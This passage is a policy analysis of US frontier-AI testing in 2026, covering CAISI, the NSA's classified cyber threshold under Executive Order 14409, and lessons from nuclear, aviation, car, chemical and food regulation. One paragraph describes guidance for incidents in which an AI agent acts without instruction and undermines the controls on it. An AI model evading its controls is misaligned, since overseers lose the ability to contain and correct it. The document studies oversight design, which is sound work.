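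CAISI both chose the measure and applied it. It gave equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, though a government worried about hacking might care far more about cyber. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but scored an estimated 32% on the cyber benchmark, against GPT-5.5's 71%. CAISI did take some sensible precautions. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it had set up the model properly. It also published its weights and formula, so others could dispute its choices.

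CAISI's public evaluations have mostly been of Chinese models, with American ones as comparisons. An earlier NIST page on the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking scored models on their alignment with Communist Party positions. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not require either side to tell the public about the tests. So even before June, the public was learning little from CAISI about the most capable models.

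### Section 3 of the order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns cyber defence, but section 3 sets up a government review of frontier models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to design the review: the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the NSA; and Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks.

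| Clause | What it provides | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | A classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and a threshold for calling one a "covered frontier model" | The NSA director sets the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others |
| 3(b)(i) | A way for developers to find out whether a model is covered | "The Federal Government" |
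| 3(b)(ii) | Government access to covered models for up to 30 days before their release to other "trusted partners" | The developer, since taking part is voluntary |
| 3(b)(iii) | Selection of the trusted partners who get early access | Government and developer together |
| 3(c) | No authority for compulsory licences or approval before release | – |

NIST has only a small part in this. The three departments had to consult its director when they designed the review, but the NSA director does not have to consult NIST on the threshold. The order does not mention CAISI, even though CAISI had been testing models for national security risks since the Biden administration.

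The order does not define "covered frontier model", and its threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was exceptionally good at helping people make biological weapons could stay below it. Crossing the threshold leads to a request for access, not a ban. The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and the public release may come much later.

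The order is less clear about who judges individual models. It says the NSA director makes "such a determination", which may refer to setting the threshold, the subject of the previous sentence. The next clause leaves the judgement on each model to the government in general. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as giving the NSA director both decisions. That seems more likely, because the NSA runs much of the process and nobody else is assigned to judge models. The detailed framework might settle the question, but it is secret.

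The Congressional Research Service worries that a voluntary review could miss models if a developer declines to take part or the criteria are too narrow. Thirty days may also be too short to find the risks. The order provided no new money, and the report points out that a central store of sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

### Guidance without test results

About a week after the signing, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* cited anonymous sources who said that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies implemented the order. CAISI continued testing internally. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI argued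 for keeping CAISI's role, while White House advisers such as the venture capitalist David Sacks worried that overzealous testing by any agency would slow innovation.

The halt was partial. On 17 July, CAISI released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which judged the Chinese model to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its launch. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. Six days later, NIST published a joint assessment by CAISI and AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against 76.2% for the leading American models, and completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts.

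Both July assessments covered Chinese open-weight models. One possible reason is that if the public knew both an American model's cyber score and whether the NSA had called it covered, people could start to work out where the secret threshold lies. No official has given this reason. In August, members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that CAISI was no longer publishing its research.

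CAISI continued to issue guidance, and in October it joined the NSA and CISA in releasing ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation in which an AI agent acts without instruction and undermines the controls on it. ExecutiveGov reports that they cover preparing for an incident, detecting it, responding, recovering and reporting. They advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agent before it resumes work, and notify the government. The practices grew out of a May workshop and drew on NIST's guidance for cybersecurity incidents and CAISI's experience running secure tests.

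These practices are useful, especially after the incidents at OpenAI and AISI that July. But they cover how a developer can run a test safely, and people outside the government can't use them to find out how dangerous a particular American model is.

The review framework itself is also secret. The White House finished it by the beginning of August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not given a publication date. Neither the government nor a developer has to release the results or even say whether a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted Astra and that the process was "productive", but outsiders can't tell what the reviewers measured or whether Astra was a covered model.

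On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* quotes their concern that customers might switch to Chinese models if the US government could cut off American ones without clear rules. They were thinking particularly of the temporary restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They also wanted the administration to work with Congress on a public legal framework. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the existing framework under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the National Cyber Director's office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing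 Framework*.

### Leaders and money

CAISI also lost two directors in 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that Collin Burns had to resign in April, only a few days into the job, after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that an official told reporters everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary. Since then Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also run CAISI.

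In November the Associated Press added, citing two anonymous former officials, that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that closer contact could bring CAISI more attention and money.

It could use both. The White House left CAISI off the list of participants when it launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on some of their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's testing, because CAISI may have found problems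 that the developers kept private, but AISI does have more than three times as many staff.

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because they don't all include the same funding. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the same amount for each of the previous two years. Transformer puts the 2026 total at about $15 million because CAISI also received a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years.

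This also explains why two comparisons with Britain differ. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's, while Transformer says AISI has almost six times as much as CAISI. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million, so both comparisons imply a similar British budget.

### Who would catch a mistake

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, is concerned that one official sets the standard and then applies it, with nobody outside who has both the expertise and the access to notice an error. It doesn't object to the NSA's involvement as such. Errors of this kind are easy to make. AISI's Zero Energy range contained a router mistake, and a token budget half as large would have made GPT-6.2 Astra look much weaker. AISI published enough about the test for readers to account for both, which the NSA's classified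 process does not allow.

The group proposes that the Department of War appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which do long-term technical work for a government sponsor. Examples include the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on money from AI developers because their contracts restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because the order gives none.

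How much this would help depends on the kind of mistake:

| Possible mistake | What an outside assessor would add |
|---|---|
| A tester misconfigures a run or gives the model too small a budget | A great deal, because a second team could repeat the run |
| The benchmark measures the wrong skill | A second opinion, provided the assessor can build its own tests |
| The threshold is too high or too low | Little, unless the assessor may question the threshold |
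| An official ignores a clear result | A written record that contradicts the decision |

Assessors who only reran the NSA's benchmark would share its blind spots. Suppose that the NSA would wrongly clear one dangerous model in five. A second team with the same error rate but entirely independent mistakes would cut that to one in 25, if a warning from either team were enough to stop clearance. But if half of the NSA's mistakes came from a flaw in a benchmark that both teams used, the two teams together would still clear about one dangerous model in nine. (The numbers are invented, and requiring both teams to clear a model would also produce more false alarms.)

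The centres are also not fully independent. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains that each has a long-term relationship with the agency that supports it, and should also give objective advice. This arrangement protects them well from AI developers, but less well from the Department of War, which includes the NSA and would choose the assessors. A centre that relies on the department for most of its work may hesitate to report that the NSA's threshold is wrong. The proposal would be stronger if a different department chose and paid the assessors, and if Congress's intelligence committees received their reports.

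CAISI could do part of this job. It is in the Commerce Department, already works with the NSA through TRAINS, and has tested frontier models for years. But this would work only if its staff could safely disagree with the NSA, and the leadership changes and informal reporting to the White House make that doubtful. The National Cyber Director would be a particular problem because his office has withheld the framework documents, and he reportedly helped stop CAISI's reports and advises the NSA director on the threshold.

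### The case for a joint body

One good reason to let a single organisation do both jobs is that few people can do either. Kratsios told Congress in July that the government struggles to recruit evaluators because they can earn far more in industry. If an agency has a dozen people who understand how models attack networks, splitting them between a team that writes thresholds and a team that runs tests could leave both teams too weak.

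The NSA also knows things that civilians don't about which attacks foreign governments can already carry out and which American defences would stop them. A sensible cyber threshold depends on both, but publishing the details could help attackers. Keeping the test and threshold secret also makes it harder for developers to train for the test or design a model that scores just below the threshold.

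Speed matters too. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, and the public summary came out on 17 July. The testing took 22 days even though the model was freely available. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days, a test of that length would leave a second body about eight days to review the results.

A joint body can also learn faster. The October practices drew on CAISI's own tests, and the NSA could revise its threshold as soon as its testers found that a benchmark had become too easy. The EU took more than three years to get from a request for standards to the first citation. Neither the practices nor the threshold went through a formal standards committee, which saved a lot of time but removed a source of criticism.

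These arguments support sharing staff more than giving one official both decisions. Experts are scarce, so the same team should probably build the tests and advise on the threshold, but someone else could still approve the threshold. This need not slow the review of a particular model, because the approval can come months before the test. Only a second check on the result would take time from the 30 days.

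The need for secrecy is a good reason for classifying the test tasks and perhaps the exact score, but not for withholding from the public what kind of harm the threshold represents, how many models the government has reviewed, or how often two runs of the same test disagree. A developer can already ask whether its model is covered, so the developers with the most to gain from working out the threshold can learn more about it than the public can.

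The strongest argument for a joint body is that it learns fast, but a body that sees the results and controls the threshold can also move the threshold to suit itself, and the NSA has interests of its own. A low threshold would give the government early access to more models, some of which might be useful for intelligence work. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. A high threshold would spare the administration arguments with companies that it wants to see beat China. There is no evidence that the NSA has shifted the threshold for either reason, but under the present arrangement there probably wouldn't be any public evidence if it had.

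CAISI combined the roles better in its DeepSeek evaluation. It chose the benchmarks and ran them, but it committed to them in advance and published its method. The NSA could likewise record each threshold before testing, log every change with a reason, and give the log to people outside the Department of War. A joint body would be reasonable with those protections, especially while experts are so scarce, but the Federation's criticism seems right if they are missing.

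### Writing CAISI into law

Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, so an administration could close it or change its purpose. A February 2026 Senate bill would establish CAISI in law, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. In the House, Obernolte and four colleagues introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on 18 June, and the Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later.

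The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it inside NIST. Under voluntary agreements, the centre would test models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other risks. It would also help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards, and would then assess whether companies were adopting them.

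So the bill keeps testing and guidance together. It would also have the centre define which AI systems count as "covered", in coordination with the Director of National Intelligence, CISA and others. The centre would have to publish this definition within 180 days, whereas the NSA's threshold isn't public. The definition would also include systems that matter for economic security, so a model could be covered under one scheme and not the other. The bill doesn't say how the two schemes should fit together.

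The centre would have no power to regulate. It would keep information from a company confidential unless the company agreed to disclosure, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. Developers would probably be more candid as a result. But if a developer's own data showed that a model was dangerous, a regulator would need to find the evidence in another source before acting on it.

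Funding remains a problem. The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, which permits Congress to provide that much later but does not guarantee it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte thought this insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that limits how much new bills can authorise. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a much broader draft in which Obernolte had already proposed $100 million a year. Parts of that draft would also have CAISI license private evaluators. The narrower bill lets the centre hire only 15 technical experts on special high salaries, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove that limit too.

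Some of the bill's provisions respond to CAISI's recent troubles. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The Commerce Secretary could study whether to move the centre out of NIST, which might give it more authority. But the section would expire after five years, and the director would have neither a fixed term nor protection from dismissal. The bill also allows but does not require the director to publish evaluations, so an administration that wanted to stop the reports again could appoint a director who preferred not to publish them.

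## Separated and combined bodies in nuclear power, transport, chemicals and food

Public agencies in other fields have combined and separated conflicting jobs for decades, and official inquiries have sometimes examined the results. This record is relevant to the dispute over the NSA's AI threshold. But people use "separation" to mean three different divisions of work, and often cite evidence about one to support another.

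| Separation | Problem it addresses | Main cases |
|---|---|---|
| Promoter from regulator | An agency that wants an industry to grow may hesitate to restrict it | US Atomic Energy Commission |
| Rule maker from tester | An agency may choose tests, or read results, to suit its own rules or policies | NHTSA and Euro NCAP (cars), European Food Safety Authority |
| Regulator from investigator | The regulator's own decisions may have helped cause an accident | US National Transportation Safety Board |

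The Federation of American Scientists' complaint about the NSA concerns the division between rule maker and tester. The Atomic Energy Commission is the best-known failure of a combined agency, but the problem there was mainly that it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

### Promoting and regulating nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: making nuclear weapons, encouraging a commercial nuclear industry, and protecting the public from that industry's hazards. A separate regulator seemed premature when the industry barely existed. But *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, concludes that the jobs proved incompatible within one agency.

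The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) role in promoting nuclear power affected its safety decisions early on. In 1956 the AEC let a group of utilities start building a new type of reactor on Lake Erie despite the reservations of its own panel of outside experts. In 1971, small-scale tests cast doubt on emergency core cooling, which is supposed to keep a reactor from melting if it loses its normal cooling water. The AEC published interim requirements before its task force had finished studying the problem, partly to avoid a debate that could slow orders for new plants. Some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared the critics' doubts. The hearings that followed took 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcripts.

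The AEC could also be strict. In June 1971 it proposed cutting the permitted radioactive releases from power plants by a factor of about 100, and the industry protested. Many critics doubted that the AEC would enforce the new limits. An agency with a stake in an industry can lose public trust even when it makes tough rules.

By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power both wanted to divide the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), but for different reasons, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *History*. Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, while President Nixon wanted an agency that would license plants faster. In October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the AEC (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The NRC opened the following January, and a separate agency, later merged into the Department of Energy, took over development.

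The NRC did much the same licensing work as the AEC's regulatory staff, but it now had the final say on safety. Four years later, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC even after the split. For example, the agency was reluctant to apply new safety standards to plants it had already licensed. The report also quoted a serving NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

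Those attitudes only partly explained the accident. Regulators and companies had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid too little attention to small failures that operators could make worse if confused. An engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned about this 13 months before the accident, but nobody gave the operators new instructions. Dividing work can create gaps as well as remove conflicts. Two NRC offices shared responsibility for the plant because it had received its licence with some safety issues unresolved.

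After the accident, the NRC stationed at least two inspectors at each site, tightened operator training and set up an office to study operating data. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants before, but nobody had put the information together. The United States has had no serious nuclear accident since, according to ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear*. The reforms after 1979 probably deserve more credit than the 1974 law, although they might have been harder to make in an agency that also had to promote reactors.

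Japan provides stronger evidence against combining the roles. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, its nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The parliamentary inquiry, quoted in beSpacific's *Report*, blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO. It attributed the root causes to organisations and regulatory systems rather than to the competence of individuals. ProPublica reports that the closeness between regulators and industry had allowed thin safety assessments that overlooked the possible effects of a major tsunami.

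The opposite worry is that a regulator with no duty to promote an industry will ignore its benefits. President Trump made this argument in *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). According to the order, companies completed 133 reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two authorised since have entered commercial operation. Trump blamed excessive caution about remote risks.

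These figures are weak evidence against the split. The NRC already existed for the last few years of the productive period, and the comparison counts reactors by when construction was authorised. From 1980, the NRC granted full-power operating licences to more than 40 reactors over about nine years, and most of these reactors already had construction permits from the mid-1970s. Some experts also blame the slow construction since then on the difficulty of financing expensive plants. The order's argument still has some merit, because failing to produce energy also harms people, including through pollution from other fuels, and a regulator judged only on accidents has little reason to consider that harm.

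The order restores part of the old mandate by requiring the NRC's mission to include "facilitating nuclear power" as well as ensuring safety. It also requires the NRC to decide on a new reactor within 18 months. In June 2025 Trump fired an NRC commissioner who had spoken out for the agency's independence. At a meeting that summer, an official involved in the reforms told colleagues to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do", according to records reviewed by ProPublica.

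*'Independence does not mean isolation'* (Acharya, 2026) reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended the agency's autonomy but thinks growing demand for power requires faster licensing. The agency has to speed up licensing with far fewer experienced people. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that 510 employees left in 16 months and only 59 joined.

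The NRC has also decided to let companies support licence applications with data from reactor projects run by the Energy and Defense departments. Nieh told senators that the NRC would not repeat fuel tests, but would check whether the results met its requirements. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that opponents worry that classified data and different risk limits could weaken civilian oversight, while the NRC says that its reviews remain independent. An independent reviewer can work well with someone else's data only if it has enough experts to notice errors in it.

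AI has no exact counterpart to the AEC, because private companies build the leading models. But governments want their AI industries to grow, and CAISI has to promote American AI abroad as well as test it. The nuclear record suggests that CAISI should no longer have to promote American AI, but that this change would achieve little if the same officials kept the same priorities.

### Investigating accidents apart from the regulator

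In June 1972, a cargo door on a DC-10 airliner burst open in flight near Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed. The crew landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, recommended changes to the door's lock and to the vents in the floor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, let the manufacturer arrange modifications voluntarily instead of issuing a binding order. In March 1974 a cargo door failed in much the same way on another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died.

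Before April 1975, the NTSB and the FAA both belonged to the Department of Transportation. Congress then made the board fully independent. It explained in the Independent Safety Board Act that investigators may have to criticise other agencies and their officials, and that no agency can do this properly unless it is completely separate from them. This is persuasive, because an FAA investigator who traced a crash to a certification mistake might be accusing a colleague or a boss. The risk is greater when the FAA has delegated some of the certification work to the manufacturer.

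But the DC-10 case also shows that independent investigation doesn't guarantee action. The NTSB had already found the fault in 1972, but the FAA failed to require a fix. The board still can't compel anyone to act, though the Secretary of Transportation has to answer its recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any. The NTSB reports that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations over the years, although some might have made the same changes anyway.

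A separate investigator also tends to start work only after an accident, so the regulator still has to look for warning signs itself. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found, in records from October 2021 to December 2024, 15,214 occasions on which a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The FAA could have done that analysis before the crash.

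Two features of the NTSB's method could be useful in AI. Airlines and manufacturers supply engineers to its investigations because they know the equipment best, but the board writes the conclusions. Courts also can't admit its findings on the cause of an accident as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to dispute those findings. AISI, by contrast, investigated its own July 2026 incident. Its report was candid, but readers had to rely on AISI to decide which of its own mistakes mattered.

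### Writing car standards and crashing cars

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for cars, buys cars to check that they comply, and can order recalls. It also runs crash tests and publishes the ratings for consumers. When these tests began in the late 1970s, NHTSA drove cars into a barrier at 35 miles an hour, while the legal standard required protection at 30.

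This combination seems to have worked reasonably well. In 2015 NHTSA estimated that vehicle safety technologies, such as seat belts and airbags, saved more than 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. That is the agency's own estimate, and it includes improvements that the law did not require. But a badly biased test would be hard to hide for long, because other laboratories can buy the same car and crash it.

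Euro NCAP, whose members include governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, has tested cars in Europe since 1997 but cannot make law. Carmakers complained at first that its criteria were too severe for any car to earn four stars for occupant protection, but the Volvo S40 did so within months. In 2002 the Swedish researchers Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall compared the ratings with real collisions between cars. They found that the risk of severe or fatal injury was about 30% lower in cars with three or four stars than in cars with two stars or no rating.

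A separate tester can therefore change an industry without any legal authority, as long as buyers care about the result. But people who buy a safe car are mostly protecting themselves and their families. Carmakers were slower to improve protection for pedestrians, who have no say in which cars other people buy. In 2009 Euro NCAP made pedestrian protection part of a single overall rating. Public ratings of AI models would probably have the same weakness. A company choosing a chatbot cares a lot about whether it leaks customer data, but much less about whether it helps a stranger attack someone else's network.

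### The 1983 report on assessing and managing risk

By the early 1980s, Americans were arguing about how their agencies regulated chemicals that might cause cancer, including saccharin, formaldehyde and asbestos. An industry group and a bill in Congress proposed moving the scientific assessment of such risks from the regulatory agencies to a separate central body. Congress asked for a study, which the National Research Council published as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983).

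The committee's first proposal, in National Academies Press' *Recommendations*, was to draw a clear conceptual distinction between risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessment describes how more or less exposure to a substance is likely to affect health, while risk management is the choice of what to do after weighing those effects against the other consequences of regulation. If the cost of a ban influences the estimate of how many people a chemical will harm, readers cannot tell the evidence from the policy, and both lose credibility.

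However, the committee didn't think assessment could be free of policy. Suppose, for example, that a high dose of a chemical causes tumours in 10% of rats, and that 10 million people receive a dose 1,000 times lower. If people react like rats and the risk falls in proportion to the dose, each person has a 0.01% risk, which means about 1,000 extra cancers. If the chemical is harmless below some level, there may be none. Experiments often can't settle which assumption is right at such low doses, so somebody has to choose one.

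That choice can be contentious. In his nuclear order, Trump told the NRC to reconsider the proportional model for radiation, which he said lacked a "sound scientific basis". The same order set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. He may have been right about the science, but the order mixed a scientific judgment with a policy goal in the way the committee wanted to prevent.

Even so, the committee rejected the proposal for a separate body, for several reasons:

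- It surveyed existing agencies and found no clear evidence that greater administrative separation reduced the influence of policy on assessments.
- Assessors need to know which options a regulator is considering, because they have to estimate people's exposure under each one. New options may appear during the work.
- Regulators need to talk to assessors to understand how good the evidence is and how much the result depends on assumptions.
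- A distant body might deliver its assessments too late or in a form that regulators can't use.
- Reorganisation would be disruptive, and it wouldn't produce the missing data on chemicals, which the committee considered the basic problem.

The committee wanted better procedures instead. An agency would publish a detailed written assessment before it decided whether to regulate. Independent scientists not employed by the agency would review the assessment before any major action, but their criticism would not bind the agency. In an emergency, the agency could act first and submit its assessment for review promptly afterwards.

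It also wanted a permanent expert board, preferably outside government, to draft common guidelines for all the agencies. The guidelines would give a default assumption for each uncertain step, and assessors could depart from it if they had scientific reasons. Officials would make the final choice of defaults. The members disagreed about what the board should do when scientists had no consensus. Some wanted it to name the option with the most scientific support, while others thought that this would present the experts' policy judgement as science.

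The US Environmental Protection Agency had already tried something similar within a single organisation. It says its early guidance on pesticides recommended analysing health data independently of economic effects.

The committee's case is persuasive, but it doesn't prove that separate organisations fail. The committee called its own judgements subjective, and a lack of clear evidence for a benefit doesn't show that there is none. Written assessments and outside review also work only if an agency takes them seriously. Nuclear regulation had an outside review panel from the start, but the Atomic Energy Commission approved the Lake Erie reactor despite the panel's reservations.

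These procedures would suit AI testing. An expert board could set default token budgets, tools and numbers of runs for cyber tests, and evaluators would have to justify any exception in writing. If a release is urgent, reviewers with security clearances could check the evidence afterwards. None of this requires moving testers out of the agency that uses their results.

### Europe's separate food assessor

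The EU, by contrast, separates food risk assessment from regulation. During the crisis over BSE, or "mad cow disease", in the 1990s, a committee of the European Parliament criticised the European Commission for putting the beef market ahead of public health. The scientific committees on food safety worked within the Commission, so people could reasonably suspect that policy had shaped their advice. In 2002 the EU created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess risks independently. The Commission and the member states still decide what to allow.

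The weedkiller glyphosate has been a hard test of this arrangement. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, IARC, classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. In November, EFSA concluded it was unlikely to cause cancer. IARC relied on published research and included studies of commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients, while EFSA concentrated on glyphosate itself and also used unpublished company studies.

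EFSA's independence from the Commission did not satisfy critics, who were more worried about its dependence on industry. EU law requires companies to supply the safety studies for their own products, and a national authority writes the first draft of the assessment. A German government institute wrote the draft for glyphosate, and a 2019 analysis commissioned by members of the European Parliament found that it had copied long passages from the manufacturers' application. The institute replied that this was normal practice.

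The EU then changed the rules on evidence. Since 2021, companies have had to notify EFSA of the studies they commission for an application, which makes it harder to leave out unfavourable ones. EFSA also publishes most of the data. This reform addressed the critics' complaint more directly than another reorganisation would have.

The political decision was no easier. In 2017 the member states renewed glyphosate's approval for five years after a long dispute. In 2023 EFSA found no critical areas of concern, though it listed several data gaps. The member states could not reach the necessary majority either for or against renewal, so the Commission renewed the approval for ten years. The 1983 committee had warned that even much better assessments would not satisfy people who disliked the eventual decision.

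The separation did make the argument easier to follow, because anyone could see that EFSA had made the scientific judgement and that the Commission had chosen to renew. An AI evaluation body outside the regulator would bring the same benefit. But if it relied on developers for its data and its access to models, it would share EFSA's main weakness.

### How much of this applies to AI

The evidence is strongest for separating promoters from regulators. The AEC's history and the Fukushima inquiry both link combining the two roles to poor safety decisions, and aviation had a similar problem. Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's mission in 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people. There is better evidence that combining the roles is dangerous than that a legal split helps, since the NRC kept many of the AEC's attitudes.

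The case for a separate accident investigator is also good, but it depends more on reasoning and particular accidents than on statistics, because flying has become much safer since 1975 for many reasons, including better engines, navigation and training. The case for separating rule makers from testers is the weakest. NHTSA makes rules and tests cars, Euro NCAP only tests them, and both have helped to make cars safer.

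All these fields had a reasonably agreed way to measure harm, which AI lacks. People disagreed about how much cancer low doses of radiation cause, but both doses and cancers were measurable. Researchers could compare crash ratings with injuries on real roads. The worst harms from AI have too few past cases to check a test against. A separate tester may therefore be just as wrong as the body that set the threshold, and nobody would discover the error from ordinary use.

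Products in these industries also changed more slowly than AI systems do. A reactor runs for decades and a car model stays on sale for years, but an AI system can become more capable without new training if it gets more time, attempts or tools. A test result can therefore become outdated even though the model hasn't changed. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design but might take only 10²⁴ in another that makes up the difference with more computation during use.

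A handover between organisations takes up a larger share of the available time when deadlines are short. A one-month handover would use about 6% of the NRC's 18-month limit for a new reactor, but all of the 30 days that American agencies get with a covered AI model. Access is also harder to get in AI. Euro NCAP can test a car without the maker's permission, whereas an outside evaluator can't buy a model that a company hasn't released.

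These differences mainly weaken the case for strictly separating rule makers from testers. They do little to weaken the case against letting a regulator also promote its industry. If anything, that case is stronger in AI, because an official who wants the industry to grow can more easily explain away a worrying result when nobody agrees on how to measure the harm.

The speed of AI would also do little to hinder a separate investigator, which starts work after an incident and need not delay a release. It would have more trouble getting evidence. Crash investigators can often examine wreckage and flight recorders, but an AI investigator would need the developer's logs, the exact version of the model and a record of the tools it had used. Developers would have to keep all of these before anyone knew an incident had happened.

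## Connecting several public bodies: Britain, Asia, Canada and France

Most countries already have several public bodies with a role in AI safety, so their practical problem is connecting them. Britain, for example, has a testing institute, a security agency, a standards organisation and more than a dozen regulators. Someone has to coordinate these bodies, and each test method, standard or warning needs an owner who keeps it up to date. Findings also have to reach the people who write the rules. If a tester thinks a result justifies a new rule and a regulator doesn't, someone needs the authority to settle the disagreement.

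### Britain's bodies

AISI and most AI policy belonged to the same ministry, DSIT, until July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the ministry. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the public sector's own use of AI. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that AI regulation went to an enlarged business department. The culture and digital department, DCMS, took over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes as the focus of much of Parliament's recent debate on AI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works for both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

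AISI is now closer to the prime minister but further from the officials who would draft a regulation. Reorganisation is also expensive. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank, that a new department costs at least £15 million upfront and much more in lost productivity. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. That is a serious risk for AISI, which relies mainly on a small number of people who could earn more elsewhere.

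The other British bodies kept their existing roles. The NCSC gives security advice. The British Standards Institution (BSI) is the national standards body and represents Britain at ISO and CEN. The AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute runs with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory, helps people follow and join standards work but doesn't issue standards. Computer Weekly reports that at least 13 regulators have remits that touch on AI, though none is dedicated to it. They include the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection and Ofcom for communications.

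This invented example shows how these bodies work together. Suppose AISI finds, before a new model is released, that it can get into bank accounts by impersonating the account holders to call centres.

- AISI can tell the developer, which may or may not fix the problem.
- The NCSC can warn the banks.
- The Financial Conduct Authority can press banks to tighten their identity checks, but it supervises financial firms rather than AI developers.
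- BSI can start work on a test method if its members want one, which would probably take years.
- The Cabinet Office can propose a law.

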